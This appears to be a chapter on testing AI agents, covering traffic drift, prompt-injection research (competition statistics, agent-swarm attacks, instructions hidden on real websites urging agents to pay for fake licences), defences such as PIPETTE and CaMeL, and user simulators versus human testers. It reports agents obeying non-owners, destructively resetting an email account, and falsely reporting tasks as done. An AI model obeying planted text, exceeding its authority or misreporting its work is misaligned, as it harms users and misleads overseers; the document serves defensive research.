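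A growing share of novices can lower an agent's overall success rate even as the agent improves. In Anthropic's data, 15% of sessions with novices reached verified success, which requires evidence such as passing tests. For people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task, the rate was 28% to 33%. If novices grew from 10% to 30% of sessions and everyone else succeeded 30% of the time, the overall rate would fall from 28.5% to 25.5%. An operator who saw only the overall rate might wrongly blame a model update for the drop.

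Typical requests can also stay the same while the rare ones change. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout the period Anthropic studied, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the user base doubled. Long turns give an agent more chances to make a mistake, so a test set that matches the median request can still miss much of the risk.

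Some changes reverse within days. In Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of June 2026, personal requests made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May, and dropped sharply the day after it. The March report found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November and February, but students in some countries were on holiday during the February sample. A shop that collects its test requests on a few Tuesdays in October will miss weekend customers and requests about returns after Christmas. Statistical alarms for drift may also go off every weekend unless they account for the calendar.

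## How adversarial prompts differ from ordinary variation

New customers and weekend traffic change the messages an agent receives, but ordinary customers aren't looking for its mistakes. People who write adversarial prompts are, so the agent can fail much more often on their messages. Suppose a refund agent wrongly pays out on one ordinary message in 10,000 (an invented figure). Customers will rarely send such a message, and usually won't notice when they do, but an attacker who finds one can send it every time.

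Ordinary customers cause the average loss, R_Q(f) in the risk formula, while an attacker with unlimited time causes something close to the largest loss over every message x they could send. A test on 1,000 typical requests estimates the average but gives almost no information about the maximum, because the worst message is probably one that no ordinary customer would write. An adaptive attacker, who adjusts each attempt based on the agent's responses, can find that message much faster than someone guessing at random.

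### From one attempt to 200

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula is the same as for the 70 journalists, with attempts in place of people. If each attempt has a p = 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 5% after 10 attempts, 63% after 200 and over 99% after 1,000. If the developer cuts p to 0.05%, the chance over 200 attempts falls to about 10%, but 2,000 attempts bring it back to 63%.

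Real attempts are not independent. The table compares measured success rates for prompt injection with the rates the formula predicts from the first attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan and appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reports the figures for Opus 4.6, which was operating a computer through its graphical interface. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the rest in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

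| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

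The measured rates are lower in every row, partly because p differs between situations. Suppose an agent never gives way in nine situations out of ten and gives way 5% of the time in the tenth, for an average of 0.5%. After 200 attempts in each situation, an attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the tenth and failed in the others. The overall success rate is therefore about 10%, compared with 63% if p were 0.5% in every situation. The lower overall rate doesn't help an operator whose agent works in the tenth situation. Another reason is that attempts resemble each other. Someone who sends 50 versions of the same failed trick is much less likely to succeed than someone who tries 50 different tricks.

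Attackers who learn from earlier attempts can keep their success rate rising as they make more attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers set 16 AI agents to attack a model in each of 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The agents shared notes and could look up the best attempts so far. An attack succeeded if the model, while working on a user's task, called an unrelated tool exactly as the planted text asked.

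With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the first 150 attempts in 34% of scenarios and all 320 in 10%. A constant risk per attempt would produce the same result, since 0.34^(320/150) is about 0.10. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the attackers succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 by the end, when a constant risk would have given about 26. With 100 scenarios that gap could be chance, but there is no sign that later attempts were less likely to succeed.

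Kurakin and colleagues also let the attackers store each successful strategy and use it in later scenarios, so the attempts were again correlated, but in a way that helped the attackers. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios when the attackers started with no stored strategies and could not add any, and in 5% when they could.

### Direct manipulation and prompt injection

A customer who lies to a refund agent is manipulating it directly. The operator can treat what the customer writes as an unproven claim, limit what any customer can get, and close the account. With prompt injection, the user may be honest. For example, a shopper asks an agent to sort their email, and a marketing message that the shopper may never open contains instructions for the agent to forward an invoice to a stranger.

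He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PIPETTE* that harmful user requests and planted text call for different defences. When the user's own request is harmful, the agent only has to refuse it. When an email contains planted text, the agent has to ignore that text and still use the rest of the email to finish the job, so stopping work is also a failure.

Tests disagree about whether direct attacks or attacks placed in content an agent reads are the bigger problem. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks and 3.77% of the attacks placed in content. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Kurakin and colleagues describe GPT-Red as a tool for hardening models as well as testing them, so the 0.05% may partly reflect training against that one attacker.

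Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, found the opposite pattern for several agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code. They built simulated versions of more than 50 services, such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and prepared attacks against agents using them. Attacks succeeded over 25% of the time even against Claude Code, the most robust agent. The highest rate was 59.6%, for an agent running on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro when the users themselves were the attackers. The attacks had already been optimised and reviewed by people, so they succeeded much more often than an attacker's first try would.

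DTap also found that agents were more vulnerable when working with email, chat and calendars than with payments or online shopping, so a shop's agent may be easier to attack through its inbox than through its payment function. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often carried out the harmful action and then refused in their reply. A test that checked only the replies would have counted those cases as safe.

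### Why a model cannot fully separate instructions from data

Exchange software can identify the price in an order because the price has its own field. A language model receives the operator's rules, the user's message and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too. The model has learned in training to give more weight to the text that follows some of them, but nothing in the software enforces this. In tests by He and colleagues on a small model, Qwen3-4B, planted text that imitated such markers hijacked the model in 46% of trials, compared with 25% for a plain request to drop its instructions.

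Even perfect labels would not solve the problem, because an agent has to act on what it reads. It should use the new delivery address in a supplier's email, but a fraudster's email with a false address looks the same. He and colleagues train agents on the rule that material they read can supply facts for a goal the user has set but cannot set a new goal. This blocks an unrelated payment but not the false address. The trading agents that resisted planted instructions but believed fabricated news had the same weakness.

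Schneier writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. A reader commenting on the post objects that the proof behind this claim concerns direct attacks, and that a model with a different design might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is fair, but the models businesses use today read both as a single stream.

Developers can also separate the two outside the model. In CaMeL, a design that He and colleagues compared with others, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material. Text on a web page then can't add a step to the plan. This makes the agent less flexible, because it has to settle its plan before it reads an email and can't add steps that the email turns out to require.

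### Planted text on real websites

Criminals already use prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that ThreatLabz, the security company Zscaler's research team, found on the open web. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings and hid instructions in parts of the page that people don't see. One site posed as software documentation and told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency to fix an error. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the real one.

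ThreatLabz sent its own agent to the sites, running it on 26 different models. Four models made the payment, including versions of Llama and Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model was fooled when the agent could compare the two. These were sandboxed tests by a company that sells security products, and they do not show how many agents in ordinary use paid.

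The size of the payment matters as much as the trick. A $3 payment would pass almost any spending limit, including the $80 cap on the newsroom vending machine's orders, but a list of approved payees in the payment software would have blocked it.

### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what people who are free to try anything do with AI agents. In February 2026, the team set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Four agents ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account, access to a shared chat server, and its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage and unrestricted command-line access. Each also had an owner with the authority to change or stop it. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents for two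 weeks, some normally and some trying to break them.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret. The agent agreed, then revealed to others that the secret existed. The researcher asked it to delete the email containing the secret, but the agent had no tool for deleting email. After more pressure, it proposed resetting its whole email account, asked twice for confirmation, and went ahead. It lost access to its mail, and nobody properly checked that the secret was gone. A rule requiring the agent to wait for an explicit yes would not have helped, because the agent did wait for one and got it from someone with no authority to give it.

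Shapira and colleagues describe 11 cases. Agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, got stuck in loops that used up resources, and mistook an impostor for their owner. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and one agent helped spread a libel. In several cases an agent reported a task as done when the system's state showed otherwise.

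The paper also describes five failed attempts. Agents recognised an instruction broadcast to all of them as a policy violation, and they refused to help someone send email under a false name. They declined to alter data files directly when they were meant to use an interface, and they rejected an attempt at social engineering. When someone asked to look at their configuration files, agents warned each other that the request was suspicious.

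Shapira and colleagues state that they were not trying to estimate failure rates, since one counterexample is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The researchers chose what to try and could persist with whatever seemed promising, so the 16 cases are a selection. Without a count of all the attempts, the 11 successes in those 16 cases don't show how often attacks on such agents succeed.

The set-up was also riskier than OpenClaw's makers intended, because the researchers did not follow the software's security advice against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. A shop that serves the public can't follow that advice, but it could rule out some of the worst outcomes by not giving its agent a command line.

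### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Red-teaming competitions, in which people compete to break a system, record the number of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition run by Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent was doing a harmless job, such as triaging email or fixing a software bug, and participants could write one piece of what the agent read. An attack counted only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action. In nearly every scenario, the agent's final reply also had to give no sign of that action.

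Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures understate how often the agents did harm, because an attack usually counted as failed if the agent obeyed the planted text but mentioned it to the user. The most robust models carried out harmful actions in about 1% to 3% of attempts.

The average success rate can be far from the risk in a particular scenario. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 over 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. At 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 80% of scenarios, but participants succeeded in 13 of the 37, or 35%, so some scenarios seem to have been much easier than others. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so three weeks of effort did not exhaust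 the attacks that worked.

Attacks also transferred from one model to another. The 44 recorded attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. A shop that uses a cheaper model is therefore exposed to attacks that someone else developed against a stronger one. Attacks that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One participant wrote every version of a template that, with only small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

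Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. But a real attacker could send several emails and build on the agent's answers, which the competition did not allow.

Gray Swan has since repeated the competition with new scenarios, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a larger contest that pays participants to break the agent products that companies sell.

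Newer models have done better. In the figures Schneier quotes, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark. Rankings depend on the test, though. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time and against the smaller Terra and Luna models 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. In OpenAI's own test of the same three models, Luna had the lowest attack success rate and Sol the highest.

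### Retraining on successful attacks

Developers often run an automated attacker against their own agent, collect the attacks that work, and retrain the agent to resist them. Security specialists call this purple-teaming. He et al. tested whether collecting more attacks makes the agent more robust.

He and colleagues ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. They retrained one copy of the model on each set of attacks, then attacked both copies with three methods that were not used in the training. These attacks succeeded on up to 47.5% of 40 test tasks against the copy retrained on PISmith's attacks, and on up to 27.5% against the copy retrained on RL-Hammer's.

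The tests covered two models and two ways of retraining, and the larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four combinations. The numbers are small: the widest gap was 19 tasks against 11, out of 40. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the team chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model. The percentages therefore come from a stress test on known weak spots and don't estimate how often the agent would fail in use.

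This is probably because many of the attacks were rewordings of the same trick. Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, it gets more reward by repeating it on new tasks than by looking for another. Both tools also reward variety, but they measure it in the text, so changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences is enough to get that reward. An agent retrained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick in any wording but may learn little about resisting others.

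He and colleagues therefore changed what the attacker earns. Their system, PIPETTE, has a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, and it builds a dictionary of the methods found so far. Each new attack gets an explainability score from 0 to 1, which measures how fully the dictionary already accounts for it. The extra reward is:

success (0 or 1) × (1 − explainability score)

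A successful attack receives 0.1 if the dictionary explains it almost completely, with a score of 0.9, and 0.8 if its score is 0.2. On attacks from outside the training data, the dictionary built from RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at a score of about 0.2, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest, with 8,299 attacks, and the copy retrained on it in the same way was successfully attacked on at most 20% of the 40 tasks. A large collection does no harm if its attacks are different from one another. The Wikipedia-seeded strategies in the coffee bean experiment were varied for the same reason.

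The second half of PIPETTE trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the material it has just read contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. After this training, pre-written attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. Attackers that kept rewriting their text for about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. The 10% rate was on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, where the same attack had succeeded on 92.5% of tasks before the training.

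A stronger attacker might do better. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues ran only one round of attack and retraining. They leave to future work further rounds, which would train the agents on attacks found against the retrained versions. They have not checked the explainability score against human judgement, and they do not claim that lack of variety is the only cause of the gap.

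### What filters cost

Retraining can make an agent worse at its job. When He and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B using RL-Hammer's attacks, teaching it to copy the recorded actions of an unattacked agent, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to 15%. A filter that checks incoming material avoids retraining but has its own drawbacks. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over five kinds of pre-written attack.

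| Defence | Attacks that succeed | User's task completed under attack | Task completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard (discards flagged material) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (discards flagged material) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL (separate planner and reader) | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE (retraining) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that discard an email or document if it looks like an attack, along with any information in it that the agent needs for the task. When attacks imitated the model's markers, only 0.24% succeeded with PromptGuard, but the agent finished the user's task just 16% of the time, compared with 32% for an agent with no defence. With PIPETTE, 1.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent finished 58% of the tasks.

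Neither filter reduced the completion rate on clean material, so an operator who tested one on ordinary traffic would see no drawback. The drawback appears once someone plants text, even if that person isn't trying to hijack the agent. A hostile seller could put suspicious-looking text in a rival's product reviews, and a shopping agent with this kind of filter might discard the reviews and then fail to recommend the product.

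### Is robustness improving?

The evidence that agents are getting better at resisting attacks is a fall in measured success rates. In an earlier Gray Swan competition that tested 22 models, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time on average, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. The average in the later competition was about 3%, though the scenarios and the definition of success had changed. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contests now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts failed, and says the laboratories' training has made such attacks much harder.

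Direct manipulation has also become more expensive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no broadly effective method that cost less than about $14,000. They did break other models, and the estimated cost of an attack varied more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models.

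Whether an adversarial prompt succeeds depends partly on who is searching for it. In the swarm experiment, three smaller Gemini models each made 150 attempts per scenario against Gemini 4 Argon and never succeeded. Argon, attacking a copy of itself with the same number of attempts, succeeded in 13% of scenarios. An operator who had tested only with the smaller models would have seen no successful attacks. Attackers can also use any improvements made to the defending models. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 withstood the full search in only 1% of scenarios.

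That experiment makes the models look somewhat weaker than the products built on them, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google normally runs around its Gemini models. The planted text also asked for harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than a theft. With those defences on, a weaker attacker still broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 attempts at each.

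Both cases can be correct if robustness is measured by how much a successful attack costs. An attacker who succeeds on 0.5% of independent attempts needs 200 attempts on average. At an invented figure of 10 pence each, that costs £20, which is worth spending to steal a television but not a mug. A lower success rate makes an attack more expensive, and hard limits on what the agent can do reduce what the attacker can gain. This calculation doesn't hold when one attack works on many agents, as the template did on nine models, because the attacker pays to find it once and can then steal from every shop that uses a similar model.

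Willison still advises against using an agent where prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a better method could succeed where 6,000 attempts failed. The refund agent can meet that standard fairly easily if the shop holds each refund for a day, which gives staff time to cancel the bad ones.

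## Testing agents with simulated users and with people

Holding each refund for a day lets staff catch the agent's mistakes after release. To find them before release, a shop has to test its agent in whole conversations, because customers answer questions, leave out details and change their minds. Paying people to play customers is slow and expensive, so most tests rely on a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. A user simulator writes to the agent, unlike Vending-Bench's ordinary shoppers, which only buy more or less as prices change.

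### How τ-bench scores a conversation

*τ-bench* has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the retail version, the agent has the shop's policy and a set of tools that read and change a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The simulated user has an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchange, Mei wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. In the instruction, Mei is also in debt, sad and very brief.

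When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one the right actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The score is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise, however the conversation went. To pass in Mei's case, the agent must make only one change to the database, the return of that bottle with a refund to the right credit card, and its messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

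This method works only if each task has a single right outcome, so the researchers ran each retail task more than 40 times with an early agent and rewrote ambiguous instructions. As a result, the simulated customer has an answer ready for almost any question, such as which card to use, while a real customer may not have decided. An agent can also pass without following the policy. It still scores 1 if it registers the return without waiting for Mei to confirm.

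### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulator with 451 adults in the United States. Participants read a customer's instructions and played that customer in a chat window. Three participants attempted each of the 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, also served 31 simulators.

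The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. The margin of error on the human figure is about 4 points, so chance does not explain the 14-point gap, although 77.8% is the most extreme of 31 results. A shop that relied on that simulator would expect 22 failures in every 100 conversations and get 36.

The simulators also wrote differently from people:

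| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant typed only a name and postcode, didn't know which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The participant bluntly repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and moved on to another change.

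Zhou, Sun and colleagues call testing with simulated users an "easy mode". Simulators volunteer information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and rarely lose patience, so the agent does not have to deal with vague or irritated customers.

### The User-Sim Index

To rank the simulators, Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

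D1 to D4 compare the simulator with people on communication style, how they give information, how they ask for and offer clarification, and how they react to errors. Each is the average score of several habits. A habit with rate M in the simulator and H in people scores 200 × min(M, H) / (M + H). Politeness, at 49.0% in the simulator and 15.3% in people, scores 48. Short messages, at 1.0% and 29.0%, score 7.

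Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people, calculated within each of five groups of tasks sorted by difficulty and then averaged. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match the participants' ratings in a survey after each conversation.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, scoring 76.0. Its weakest component was communication style, at 45.1, while the other five ranged from 74.3 to 88.1. Comparing one group of participants with another gave a score of 92.7, which is a realistic upper limit for a simulator.

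The index weights all six parts equally, so it can mislead an operator who mainly wants to know the failure rate. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 on communication style, but its calibration error was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a higher index than GPT-4o, 74.7 against 71.2, but a larger calibration error, 0.111. Zhou, Sun and colleagues advise reporting the parts separately for this reason.

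GPT-5-mini scored worse as a simulated user when prompted to act more human. The prompt included instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show uncertainty and frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But the share showing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and displays of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was one prompt on a small set of tasks, so a better prompt might work.

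### When the customer and the database disagree

Participants also said whether the agent had done what they asked. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. If those shares apply to all 495 conversations, about 180 failed the check, and participants judged about 127 of them successful.

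Some of the 33% were probably correct refusals. Participants could mark a task as blocked by company policy, and 81% of the conversations they marked this way had passed the check. The 70.6% is harder to interpret. Later audits found faulty tasks in this version of the benchmark, so the check may have rejected some acceptable outcomes. But participants can also miss mistakes and leave the chat satisfied, for example after a refund to the wrong card or one the policy forbids. A shop needs both the check, which measures whether its records are right, and the survey, which measures whether the customer is happy.

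Replacing the survey with a language model's ratings would not solve this. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than participants did, and overstated how willing they were to use it again.

### Dialect, age and country

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each completed four of 18 retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. In a separate test on all 115 retail tasks, they changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

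With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The rate was 50.6% for white participants who mostly used Standard American English and 39.4% for Black participants who mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE). This gap remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was 8 percentage points among people under 35 and 19 among those over 54, though the older group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The agent chose the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% of those with Standard American English speakers.

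The two groups differed in race as well as dialect, and participants reported their own dialect, so the study can't establish that wording alone caused the gap. Wording probably contributed, given the earlier experiments that changed only the grammar of test questions. Among participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

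Simulated users understated success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderate ones. Seshadri and colleagues graded difficulty by running each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each success count from zero to five. US participants succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where every run had failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where three of the five runs had succeeded.

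Part of the result on hard tasks comes from the grading method. A task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing five times in a row and being graded as a 0% task. A later measurement would tend to show a higher success rate, even with the same simulator. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by grading difficulty on the average over all their simulators. The grading method does not explain the shortfall on moderate tasks as easily.

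### How far "easy mode" explains the gap

Both studies found that simulators were at least about twice as polite as people, and that the agent generally did better with simulators. But the average gap in the four-country study was small. That study selected tasks to give a simulated success rate of 50%, and the rate with US participants was only 5 points lower. The simulator matched the average result for speakers of Standard American English but overstated success for AAVE speakers by almost 11 points. The 14-point gap in the larger study is not comparable, because it compares people with the most favourable of 31 simulators.

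*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) casts doubt on one part of the explanation, that agents succeed because simulators give information too early. Jain and Sandhu tested GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks with seven different simulators, and mean success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. The simulators were instructed to wait until the agent asked for information, and breaking this rule was their most common fault. Yet the agent's success rate was about 4 points lower on average when they broke it. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the simulator gave information early, so the test measured less of its ability to gather information, but the score barely changed. A weaker agent that forgets to ask for an order number might benefit more from getting information early.

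Simulators can also make a test too hard. When a simulator in the same experiment strayed from the customer's goal, the agent's success rate fell by 52 points. In the 451-person study, four small models trained to imitate people produced success rates below the human baseline, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to poor instruction-following. A simulator that is too cooperative but often fails to follow its instructions could match the human success rate by accident, because the two errors can cancel out.

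People playing a role also make mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 62.2% of the human failures to the user, compared with 40.0% of the simulated ones. Some of the human participants had misunderstood their script or only partly followed it. Real customers have no script, so they may do somewhat better in this respect. They may do worse in others, since the script supplies an email address and often an order number.

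In the same conversations, the agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but 24.5% of those with people. A developer who read only the failures with simulated users would spend most of the time on the agent's execution errors and little on helping it detect when a customer has misunderstood.

### Simulators built from real conversations

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built 7,275 user profiles from WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o turned each user's messages into up to 15 instructions, such as leaving out final punctuation, with examples in the user's own words. The simulator then received a profile along with its task.

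A GPT-4o judge tested the profiles by comparing 600 simulated conversations with the real ones on five traits. The match rate rose from 24.2% without profiles to 45.3% with them. One trait, technical knowledge, already matched 93% of the time without a profile. On the other four, which cover style and behaviour, the average rose from about 7% to 33%, so the simulated users still differed from the real ones in most comparisons.

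Zhu and colleagues also ran the profiles on τ-bench, with six models playing the customer and GPT-4.1 as the agent. The average success rate fell from 48.3% to 45.1% on airline tasks and from 68.4% to 64.9% on retail tasks. They interpret the drop as realistic difficulty, but it may be noise, because drawing different profiles at random moved a model's result by an average of 8.0 points on airline tasks and 5.9 on retail tasks. No people attempted these tasks in the study, so we can't tell whether the lower scores are closer to the agent's success rate with real customers.

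Zhu and colleagues found three ways a profile could make a conversation fail. In one example, a customer who wrote in capitals asked for a refund as compensation, and the agent took it as a request to cancel, a misunderstanding a shop would want to find. In another, a simulator with a terse profile left out which reservations to cancel, and the agent cancelled four instead of two. That failure came largely from the simulator, because a traveller who wanted to keep two flights would probably have mentioned them. In the third, the customer was meant to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but a simulator with a hesitant profile mistakenly agreed to cancel at the first attempt.

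Telling a simulated user to show emotion is a poor substitute for real data. Some original τ-bench instructions call the customer "extremely distraught". Playing this customer, Llama 3 wrote out sobs and choked-back tears, while GPT-4o wrote one sentence about being upset. Removing such instructions raised average retail success from 61.4% to 68.4%, so part of the original difficulty came from simulated customers portraying emotion poorly.

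Other researchers train a model directly on the user's side of real conversations. *Flipping the Dialogue* reports that GPT-4o's score on coding and maths conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when such a model played the user. It also found that better assistants make worse user simulators. But a drop in the assistant's score does not prove that the simulated user is realistic. UserLM-8B, a model of this type, scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index and sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. *OdysSim* (2026) reports better results with another 8-billion-parameter model, which nearly matched people's reactions to errors on the same benchmark.

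A simulator's rank depends heavily on the test. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that its 9-billion-parameter simulator scored 94.0 on RealUserSim's five-trait comparison, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 80.6. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) ranked the same simulator last of six in a test based on 351 real sessions where people and agents built things such as web apps.

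Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested the measures by sabotaging simulators in ten ways, such as telling them to approve broken work or to favour one agent. Three published sets of measures each detected only five or six of the ten. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index separated sabotaged groups from normal ones little better than chance. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they designed it after seeing what the others missed.

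Simulated users that sound human are not necessarily useful for testing agents. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding agents, four annotators tried to tell real users from simulated ones and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to chance. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reused human conversations from the 451-person study and found that the simulators that sounded most human did not always reproduce the agent's successes and failures with people. In the comparison by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, the simulator that best reproduced users' overall behaviour put 26 of 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did, while another that matched behaviour less well got 30 pairs right.

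The best evidence that grounding helps comes from a training experiment. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant against different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat beat the original assistant in 58% of comparisons. The copy trained with a model that was only told to play a user won 51%, no better than chance. These were open-ended chats without tools, and in an automated test the benefit was largest in creative writing and absent in maths and coding, so a refund agent might gain less.

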